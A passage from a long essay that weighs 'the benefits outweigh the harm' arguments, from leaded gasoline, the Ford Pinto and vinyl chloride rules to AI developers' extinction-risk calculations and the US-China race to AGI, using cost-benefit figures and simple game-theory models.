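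But nobody with authority examined the alternatives to lead. The New York *World* reported that the conference's organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives, then decided that this was outside its scope. The Surgeon General afterwards appointed a committee to report on the health hazards of selling and using leaded gasoline (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926, *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities Appointed by the Surgeon General*). One member, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, recommended an intensive search for less poisonous additives, but his recommendation had no effect.

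The companies' conduct also counts against them. According to a 1936 DuPont legal history, General Motors at first saw lead partly as a stopgap, since high-compression engines would make the oil last longer and could later switch to alcohol. That would have been a respectable argument for a temporary hazard. But when drillers opened new fields in the late 1920s and the expected shortage receded, the companies kept selling lead. Midgley had calculated in 1923 that lead could earn $36 million a year, which explains their decision better than the oil shortage does.

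### What the lead did

Ethyl resumed sales in 1926. Kehoe's rule prevailed for decades, and much of the evidence of harm came only as refiners were removing lead from gasoline. Between 1976 and 1980, during that reduction, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 points each, with larger losses among people born in the 1960s and 1970s. The figure is approximate because it comes from a model that combines blood surveys with records of gasoline use.

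From 1975, most new American cars needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins their catalytic converters. Regulators cut the permitted amount of lead to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986 and banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Refiners replaced lead with better refining and other additives. Most American gasoline now contains about 10% ethanol, the fuel Midgley was promoting in 1921.

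### When the good does need the risk

The chemotherapy drug cisplatin damages the kidneys and hearing. It works by damaging the DNA of dividing cells, and nobody has found a way to confine that damage to tumours. Before cisplatin came into use in the 1970s, testicular cancer that had spread killed most patients. Treatments based on the drug now cure most patients with the disease at that stage. Doctors still reduce the hazard where they can, for instance by giving fluids to protect the kidneys. The patient who takes the risk is also the one who may be cured, and he can refuse treatment.

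An argument of this kind can also be right at first and become wrong as conditions change. The oral polio vaccine caused about one case of paralysis for every 2.4 million doses in the United States, a risk worth taking while polio was common. By the 1990s, the only polio that people caught in the country came from the vaccine, eight or ten cases a year. An injected vaccine carried no such risk, and American doctors switched to it in 2000.

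### Who gains and who gets hurt

Even if the benefits exceed the harm and depend on the hazard, they may go to people other than those harmed. Leaded fuel gave motorists smoother engines, but refinery workers and children beside busy roads were exposed to much of the lead. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines an accident at a television station that leaves a technician receiving painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think they should interrupt it, however many millions are watching, since small pleasures for many viewers do not justify leaving one man in agony.

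Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, reply that we make such trades all the time. Governments build highways knowing that some people who never drive will die on them. A ban also harms people, such as the farmer who can no longer afford fuel. If a society accepts every project whose benefits exceed its harms, most people will gain from most projects, and nearly everyone will gain overall during their lifetime.

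The argument that the benefits outweigh the harm is good when the harms fall on different people each time, but much weaker when the same people keep losing, as workers in dangerous trades often do. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Their test doesn't require the winners to pay that compensation, so passing it would not by itself have helped Standard Oil's workers at Bayway.

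If the benefits outweigh the harm, there should be enough money to compensate the people who are hurt. Since 1988 the United States has taxed vaccines at 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, and used the money to compensate the few people they injure. One of the New Jersey lead plants instead docked workers a day's pay for skipping their daily bath. Money cannot bring back the dead or undo brain damage, so consent matters more for the worst harms. Unlike a cancer patient choosing treatment, a child beside a busy road cannot consent.

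### Cures, growth and the cost of delay

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, cure most diseases and speed up growth in poor countries. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is mostly about the dangers, but he still expects "a hugely better world" for those who get through them. Leaders of other companies make similar claims. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told CBS in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in a decade or so.

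If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it would let people die who could have been saved. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder". Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that Amodei speaks of his father's preventable death in nearly every long interview, so there is no reason to think he invokes the sick only for effect. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that everyone alive will die without it, so even a large risk may be worth taking. He still favours a pause before full deployment in many of the cases he models.

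Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. A year's delay would then save lives on average if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800. If nobody used the year to make AI safer, the delay would only lead to more deaths. These inputs are guesses, so we can't use the calculation to decide whether to wait. But anyone who counts the deaths from delay also has to estimate how much the delay would reduce the risk.

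Some of the delay comes from drug regulation rather than from AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through regulators, and that without reform AI would overload those regulators. If he is right about the overload, a better model that arrives a year earlier would mostly lengthen the queue for approval. Faster approvals would help patients without making any AI system more dangerous.

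### Which benefits need the most capable models?

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps chemists design drugs, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. AlphaFold cannot write a computer virus or copy itself to another machine. But narrow systems can also be hazardous. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reversed the goal of a program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and in under six hours the program proposed 40,000 toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

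The larger promises do seem to need general systems. Amodei's "powerful AI" would outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. A system that could take over most of medical research would probably need similar abilities, which would also make it dangerous if terrorists used it or if no one could control it. On this point AI developers have a better argument than Ethyl had, because skill at designing medicines is hard to separate from skill at designing poisons.

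Developers can choose how fast to develop models and who can use them. They could give their most capable models only to supervised laboratories, or wait to train the next model until they understand the last one. Existing models would keep working in the meantime, so the benefits people already get from them don't justify training a more dangerous one.

So far the evidence of benefit is real but well short of the promises. Amodei points to progress in mathematics, programming and biology. In mathematics, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many come with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. In programming, MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no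 matching rise in downloads. In biology, Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A Copenhagen group told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. None of these results is a cure, though any might contribute to one.

One might expect a company that cared mainly about cures to sell mainly to medical researchers. According to Dubach, Anthropic's customers include Pfizer and Novo Nordisk, but also an airline and an insurer. Anthropic could fairly reply that general sales pay for the research, as long as the money is actually spent on it.

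Amodei himself fears that the benefits will be shared unequally, in an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He suggests long-term income support, funded by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains. That could compensate people for lost wages, but nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe, who would include people who had never used AI. Bostrom's surgeon would need the patient's consent, but a developer cannot get consent from eight billion people. The nearest substitute is a decision by governments that answer to them. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that fail safety tests, as they can ground an unsafe aircraft. Where governments lack that power, each developer decides for everyone whether the benefits are worth the risk.

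## Putting a price on deaths

Showing that a product's benefits outweigh the deaths it causes requires measuring both in the same units, and economists and regulators normally use money. On this argument, a safety measure is worth taking only if it costs less than the value placed on the deaths and injuries it would prevent, so a firm may leave out any measure that costs more. If this argument were sound, a car maker would be justified in selling a car it knew would burn some of its passengers, provided the repair was expensive enough. The argument depends on the price put on each death, the number of deaths counted, and whether the firm is entitled to make the trade on other people's behalf.

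### What the price measures

Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for small cuts in risk that prevent one expected death. That total is called the value of a statistical life. It is not the amount any of them would accept in exchange for certain death. Economists estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

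Regulators put a price on deaths because they cannot pay for every precaution. A highway agency implicitly sets a price each time it turns down a guardrail. If it never states that price, it may spend $50 million to save a life on one road while leaving undone a $1 million repair that would save a life on another. The U.S. Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million per death prevented.

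Agencies used to value a death mostly by the earnings lost. In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, put the cost of a road death at $200,725. Lost production made up $173,300 of that, and the victim's pain and suffering $10,000. This method puts a very low cost on the death of a retired person. Asking what people would pay for safety gives figures roughly ten times as high, and so tends to favour stricter rules. In 1982 the White House budget office delayed a rule on labelling dangerous chemicals at work because the costs seemed to exceed the benefits. After an outside economist revalued the deaths, the benefits exceeded the costs and the rule went ahead.

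### Ford's table

In 1970, Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car with a fuel tank behind the rear axle that could burst in a rear-end collision. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) blamed Ford's eight-year delay in fixing the tank on an internal "cost-benefit analysis" that put a dollar value on human life. The magazine's evidence was a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby. The magazine reprinted their calculation as *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage Associated with the Static Rollover* (1977).

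| Item | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars modified | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks modified | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
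| **Costs** | | | **$137.5 million** |

The sums are right, except that the printed total for costs is $137 million instead of $137.5 million. AGSM, an Australian business school, gave its students the same table with the comment "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto."

Ford did not base any such decision on this analysis. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Grush and Saunby's figures went to NHTSA, which was proposing a rule on fuel leaks when cars roll over. They had nothing to do with rear-end collisions, and the table's heading in Mother Jones included the word "rollover". The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's American sales by all manufacturers, and the $200,000 was NHTSA's own figure, rounded. Ford had already been selling the Pinto for three years at the time of the analysis.

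The calculation still deserves criticism, mainly for the dollar value it put on a death. With the other figures unchanged, the modification becomes worth its cost once that value exceeds about $689,000. The Transportation Department's present value is about $1.9 million in 1973 dollars. Americans were poorer in 1973 and would have paid less for safety, but the break-even value is only about a third of the department's. The number of deaths was uncertain too. In 1983 federal evaluators estimated that the finished fuel-system standard prevented 400 deaths a year, but a later evaluation found no effect on deaths. NHTSA adopted the rollover test despite the calculation.

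### What Grimshaw did establish

In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie ran into it at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Lilly Gray, the driver, died of her burns. Her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns and sued Ford. The jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, and the trial judge cut the sum to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

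The evidence was about the Pinto's own design. In Ford's crash tests, tanks had leaked or torn at 21 miles per hour. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have added a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space, which would have protected the tank in crashes at 34 to 38 miles per hour. In April 1971 managers discussed a report on how much the company would save by putting off even minimal repairs. The judges found ample evidence of "conscious disregard" for customers' safety.

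But the court had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so it decided only that a jury could reasonably see it this way. The case depended heavily on Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests. The court did not find that Pintos were unusually deadly. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draws on Schwartz, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars generally. The Pinto's rate for rear-end fires was somewhat higher, at 2.74 against 2.24. Mother Jones had estimated at least 500 burn deaths, but federal investigators had counted 27 deaths in rear-end fires by 1977, along with 24 people who survived their burns.

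At the prices in the 1973 memo, those deaths and injuries come to $7.0 million. Putting the $15.30 package into the 1.4 million cars in Ford's 1978 recall would have cost $21.4 million, so at $200,000 a death the package was not worth fitting. But the court also heard of a $2.35 shield between the axle and the tank. Fitting it to the same cars would have cost $3.3 million, which was worth spending if the shield prevented half the harm. Ford fitted a plastic shield in the recall, years after its recall office, where Dennis Gioia worked, had seen no reason to act. In 1970 the company could not have known how many people would die, but if it had taken even the low price seriously, it would have had good reason to work out what a $2.35 part might save.

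### Two more calculations

In June 1973 Edward Ivey, a General Motors engineer, estimated what fuel fires were costing his company. He assumed that they killed at most 500 people a year in GM cars, valued each death at $200,000, and divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on the road, which gave $2.40 per car. He then calculated that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car.

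Ivey's second figure is far too low by his own assumptions, because it counts only the deaths in a car's first year. GM was building about 5 million cars a year. If fires cost $100 million a year, preventing them all would be worth about $20 per new car once every GM car had the improvement. Lawyers for six people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu later said that a safer tank would have cost $8.59. At Ivey's price per death, that tank would have been worth the money if it prevented more than 43% of the deaths. A Los Angeles jury awarded the six $4.8 billion in punitive damages in 1999, and the judge reduced it to about $1 billion. GM maintained that Ivey was a junior employee and that nobody had based a decision on his memo.

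Philip Morris commissioned the consulting firm Arthur D. Little to calculate how smoking affected the Czech government's budget in 1999. In the calculation, which became public in 2001, the consultants counted 20.3 billion koruna in taxes and duties, plus 1.2 billion saved on pensions, housing and health care because smokers died early. After subtracting 15.6 billion for medical treatment and other costs, they reported a gain of 5.8 billion koruna, about $147 million.

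The study counted only the government's money, so it treated a pensioner's death as a saving. Smoking was killing roughly 20,000 Czechs a year, so the surplus disappears if each death is counted as a loss of more than about $7,000 to the person who died. Much of the tax was also no gain to the country, because smokers who quit would have spent the money on other taxable things. Philip Morris apologised and cancelled similar studies in other countries.

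### Punishing the firm that calculates

After cases like these, a company's lawyers might well advise it not to put a price on deaths in writing. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether that would be good advice. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident. In some versions, the manufacturer had carried out a risk analysis, found that a safety improvement was not worth its cost, and left it out. The kind of analysis also varied between versions.

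Companies that had done an analysis were more likely to face punitive damages, and *Corporate Risk Analysis* reports that even sound analyses did not protect them. Putting a higher value on life made the penalties larger. Viscusi's explanation is that jurors used the company's figure as an anchor, or starting point, for the award. A firm that valued a life at $3 million would fix more defects than one that used $1 million, but jurors would penalize it more for the defects it left.

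In Viscusi (2002), *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, though the size of the awards varied with how the analysis was presented. In a second experiment, mock jurors were unwilling or unable to follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards. In Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, state judges did better than jurors and were less inclined to think that only zero risk is acceptable.

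These experiments used hypothetical cases, and the first result did not surprise everyone. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, pointed to the uproar over the Pinto, which may have taught Americans to distrust such sums. In 2008, in Exxon's appeal against punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rely on a body of mock-jury research, including a book to which Viscusi contributed, because Exxon had paid for part of the research. The funding is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiments, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

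Jurors may also have better reasons than Viscusi allows. One of his examples is the case of a six-year-old boy who died when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, which an appeals court later threw out. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. Chrysler sold about 4 million of the minivans, so building the latch in from the start would have cost a little over $2 million, less than American regulators were then willing to spend to prevent a single death. A jury that accepted cost-benefit analysis could still reasonably object to Chrysler's decision not to use the stronger latch.

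Still, if a firm is punished for doing the calculation, its engineers will go on choosing between a cheap part and a safer one, but nobody will write down how many people the cheap one might kill. *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's highest court had encouraged manufacturers to weigh risks against benefits. Schwartz believed that many companies were reluctant to do so because juries found it unconscionable. It would be better to punish bad decisions and to treat a failure to investigate an obvious danger as an aggravating factor.

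### When pricing is defensible

A price on deaths is easiest to defend when the people who pay for safety are also the people it protects. Ford's rollover table roughly met that condition, since buyers would have paid the $11 and they and their passengers would have been in the cars. The price was too low, but outsiders could find that mistake because the table was addressed to a public agency, which could check the figures and reject the conclusion, and did.

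The Pinto's buyers had no such protection. They took the risk in exchange for a slightly cheaper car, and nobody told them about the crash tests. Some might have declined to pay $15.30 more for a car that cost about $2,000. Viscusi's case for leaving safety to the market assumes that consumers know what they are buying, and he accepts that firms may otherwise leave out improvements worth their cost. People in other cars, and children, could not have agreed to the bargain even if Ford had advertised it. The objection that gains to many cannot always make up for a grave loss to a few also applies here.

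Regulators sometimes set the acceptable risk before anyone does the calculations. In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission announced that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. The limit is public, so people can argue that it is too strict or too lax, and the companies that profit from the plants didn't choose it.

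### Extinction in the same sum

Some AI developers now weigh the risk of human extinction against the good AI might do. In 2024 Elon Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% or 20%, and said the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one.

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, so it cannot settle how to price large ones. If a person would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the method values their life at $10 million, but they would not accept that sum to be killed. Even for a 1% risk of death, the method values avoiding it at $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. The economist Charles Jones used that comparison in 2025 to argue that spending several per cent of national income on making AI safer could be worthwhile.

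His better-known model, published in 2024, is about when to stop. Suppose AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* each year, but each year of using it brings a chance δ of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep what it has gained. In the simplest version, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Jones relied on estimates of the value of a statistical life to make a year of life worth six times a year's consumption. After *T* years the chance of survival is e^(−δ*T*) and well-being is 6 + *gT*. Multiplying the two gives expected well-being, which is highest when

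*T* = 1/δ − 6/*g*.

With 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk, the best choice is 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold, and there is a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

In a more cautious version, extra consumption loses value faster, so no amount of it can raise well-being by more than a sixth. The table shows the recommendation from each version at 10% growth for three guesses about the yearly risk.

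| Yearly extinction risk | Simplest version: years of use, total risk | Cautious version: years of use, total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 2% | Never use it | Never use it |

In the simplest version of the model, a fourfold change in the yearly risk cuts the recommended use of AI from 140 years to none, and nobody knows the risk that precisely. A lower yearly risk also makes a larger total chance of extinction acceptable in that version, because people use the technology for longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that a risk of a few per cent can easily look like a rational gamble for humanity, a result that surprised its author. Selfish actors would accept still more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

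Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI would also lengthen their lives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes this argument furthest. If people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 after a successful transition to superintelligence, launching it increases expected years of life for any chance *p* that everyone dies below about 97%, because (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is then greater than 40.

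This calculation counts only people alive today. Bostrom says in his posting of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out the case for minimising extinction risk for its own sake, and that a full judgement would have to consider other factors. Critics noticed that *p* could equally stand for the share of people who die. The formula would then approve of killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom defended the calculation as one component of a more plausible view, and agreed that people also care about things it omits, such as their children's happiness. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means that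 the 97% figure alone cannot justify taking such a risk.

AI developers are aware of this argument. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". He was describing the paper's view, and the summary is not evidence that Anthropic makes decisions this way.

A developer that did would be in a weaker position than Ford was with its rollover table. Ford could start from records of burned cars, while the probability of extinction is a guess. The developer would also be risking other people's lives for profits it would keep. At $10 million a death, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for 100,000 deaths before it ran out of money, and any further losses would fall on the victims or the state. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes making developers insure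 against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they jointly own, which would have reason to inspect them. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but the incentive he describes is real. No policy could cover extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

The main developers publish test results and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but not the chance of catastrophe they would accept or the calculation that would justify it. After the Malibu verdict, a cautious lawyer would advise them not to put such a calculation in writing. Governments could require developers to produce one, publish it, and make clear that developers will be held responsible for the risks they take, not for estimating them.

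## "The nation and the economy need it"

A firm can also argue that requiring it to make its product safe would harm people far beyond its own customers. This argument combines an economic claim, that controls would ruin an industry the country depends on, with a security claim, that they would leave the country weaker than its enemies. The two claims need different evidence. If the economic claim were enough to justify a hazard, an industry could escape control by growing large. The security claim would permit much greater hazards, because people who fear for their country's survival will accept dangers they would never accept for cheap plastic.

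### Vinyl chloride, 1974

In January 1974, B. F. Goodrich told the US government that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride causes. Other companies soon reported similar deaths. In April the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50. After mice exposed to 50 ppm developed the same cancer, OSHA proposed to allow no detectable level, which in practice meant about 1 ppm.

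The Manufacturing Chemists' Association had already said that a limit below 50 ppm would mean "liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such predictions. In July a witness for Hooker Chemical predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs. The largest figures came from Arthur D. Little, the firm that later did the Czech smoking study. Its consultants told the plastics industry that the country could lose 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65–90 billion of production a year, according to *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened*, a trade magazine article of August 1974.

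The consultants got those figures by assuming that every PVC plant in the country would shut at once and that manufacturers would find few substitutes within a year. The figures may have been about right on those assumptions. But the dispute was over whether the limit would shut the plants, and the consultants had not estimated the cost of complying with it.

The Labor Department's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, did estimate that, and its report gave the industry some support. Snell thought engineers could lower the average level to 2–5 ppm in plants that made vinyl chloride and 10–15 ppm in plants that turned it into PVC. It expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise 4% under a limit of 2–5 ppm but 72% if no detectable level were allowed. The industry offered to reach an average of 10 ppm by October 1976.

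OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm, averaged over a working day, and required respirators wherever engineering could not achieve it. The manufacturers sued and lost in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), where the retired Supreme Court justice Tom Clark wrote that they needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". Goodrich had already cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 within months, but no manufacturer had shown that it could reach 1 ppm. *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a contemporary note in the Environmental Law Reporter, criticized the judges for treating feasibility "almost cursorily".

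The industry complied fully within 18 months. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, companies spent $228–278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion OSHA's consultant had predicted. Production capacity fell slightly, but customers could still get PVC. Companies mostly sealed leaks, improved ventilation and automated dirty jobs, as OSHA had expected. Within a year of the rule, they could also buy a new process that removed vinyl chloride from the resin and improved production.

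The manufacturers' premise was false, but some of them probably believed much of it, as an outside consultant had. Their earlier conduct is harder to defend. Dow had recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961, but the rest of the industry kept its limit at 500 ppm. By January 1973 companies knew that European researchers had found tumours in rats at 250 ppm, half the permitted level, but they did not tell the government's research institute until July. Companies that expected controls to be ruinously difficult had good reason to start work on them early.

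### How good are the forecasts?

The Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's expectations for eight rules, most of them controversial, with the actual outcomes. Expected and actual costs can be compared for four of the rules.

| Rule and industry | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in all | $228–278 million | Controls were cheaper than expected |
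| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills were replacing old machinery anyway |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | Most plants did not meet the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $24 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went further than the rule required |

Lead smelters spent little because they gave workers respirators and better washing facilities instead of cleaning the air. In 1994 most plants still exceeded even the old limit. Several small smelters had closed, although falling lead prices and environmental laws also hurt them.

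In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for a larger sample of 28 rules and found a similar mixture. Predictions of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. But for OSHA and EPA rules, predictions of the cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as too high. Total costs were lower than predicted partly because the rules had less effect than the agencies had predicted and some firms did not comply, which also meant the public got less protection than expected.

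Most of these forecasts came from regulators, so the study does not show how much industries exaggerate. But it is a reason to be sceptical of any forecast of ruin, especially one that assumes nobody will find a cheaper method.

Even an accurate forecast of ruin might justify only help for the people who would lose their jobs, though their losses can be large. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s were earning about 25% less several years later. A government can compensate such workers, retrain them or phase a rule in slowly without requiring other workers to keep breathing a carcinogen.

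AI developers should therefore say what a particular control would cost. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield expects reporting and safety testing to cost a small fraction of what developing a frontier model does. A ban on training larger models would cost far more. It would then be reasonable to ask, as Arthur D. Little did, what happens when supply stops, though people could keep using existing models.

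### The case for beating China

The most important use of the security claim today is the argument that the United States must build advanced AI before China does. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects examples of the argument before criticising it. In 2024, a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative" that America and its allies win the race. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building advanced AI first.

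This is a serious argument. A country whose AI could do the work of millions of scientists and engineers might design better weapons, break into its enemies' networks and track their missile submarines before those enemies could respond. The Chinese government already censors and watches its own citizens, and with that much power it could do the same to others, perhaps permanently. If American companies paused, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. A rival has also failed to match American restraint before. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

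For this to justify going as fast as possible, four things must be true:

- China is racing, or will race whatever America does;
- the country that leads gains a decisive advantage;
- China would not match American restraint;
- winning would not bring a catastrophe as bad as losing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing when it makes most of its AI decisions in order to get to AGI first. By that definition, a country that keeps a lead while it tests carefully is not racing, so their paper is not an argument for letting China win.

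### Is there a race, and what would the winner get?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that there was a race, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between rival countries, and many companies published their models' weights. They also cited a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in China's public statements or spending that it was racing to AGI.

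One reply is that a government can prepare in secret, and that China could start racing later even if it isn't racing now. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That shows strong competition, but it doesn't show that China would ignore the danger to get ahead. Fear of a rival can also outlast the evidence for it. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on building one, he left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

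Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a small lead in the AI race may not be decisive. An army with today's AI might be helpless against one whose AI is 30 generations ahead, but not against one whose AI is a single generation ahead. The leader would still need factories to turn designs into weapons, and a rival could sabotage the leader's data centres or steal its models. Security experts rate protection against theft on a five-level scale, and AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, which is too low to keep out a determined state.

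Supporters of racing answer that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems improve their own successors. It might, but the leader would then have less time to check each new system, and would gain no advantage from an AI it lost control of. A more modest reply is that even a limited military advantage is worth having. That is true, but it justifies much less risk than the survival of the free world would.

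### Would China match American restraint?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racing view as a game in which each country either races or holds back. They then lower two of the payoffs, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit and winning is less valuable. These payoffs are for the United States, and China's are the mirror image.

| What happens | Racing view | Revised |
|---|---|---|
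| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only the United States races | 4 | 3 |
| Only China races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

On the racing view, America and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the revised payoffs that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In the strict sense they are right, but racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if China races. So the revised table does not favour restraint unless American restraint makes China less likely to race. Let *q* be the chance that China races if America does, and *r* the chance that it races if America holds back. America's expected payoff is 3 − 2*q* from racing and 3 − 3*r* from holding back. Holding back is better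 when

*r* < ⅔*q*.

If China were 90% likely to race against a racing America, American restraint would have to bring that below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact fraction, because only the order of their payoffs matters. But the calculation shows that their case depends on how much America can influence China's choice. They think America has a good deal of influence, because when one country races, it convinces its rival to race too. They take no position on what America should do if China were certain to race.

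The history of arms control suggests that the answer depends partly on inspection. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, and both countries destroyed the weapons they had promised to. Belfield proposes similar inspections for AI. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, so an international agency could keep a register of chips and inspect large data centres. Only countries that accepted inspection could import the chips. The plan would work less well if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips, or on chips scattered among many small sites, or if China made enough of its own.

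Without an agreement, America could threaten to sabotage any project that went too far. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might slow both countries for a time, but they worry that if cyberattacks stopped working, America would be left threatening to fire missiles at a data centre.

### Winning and still losing

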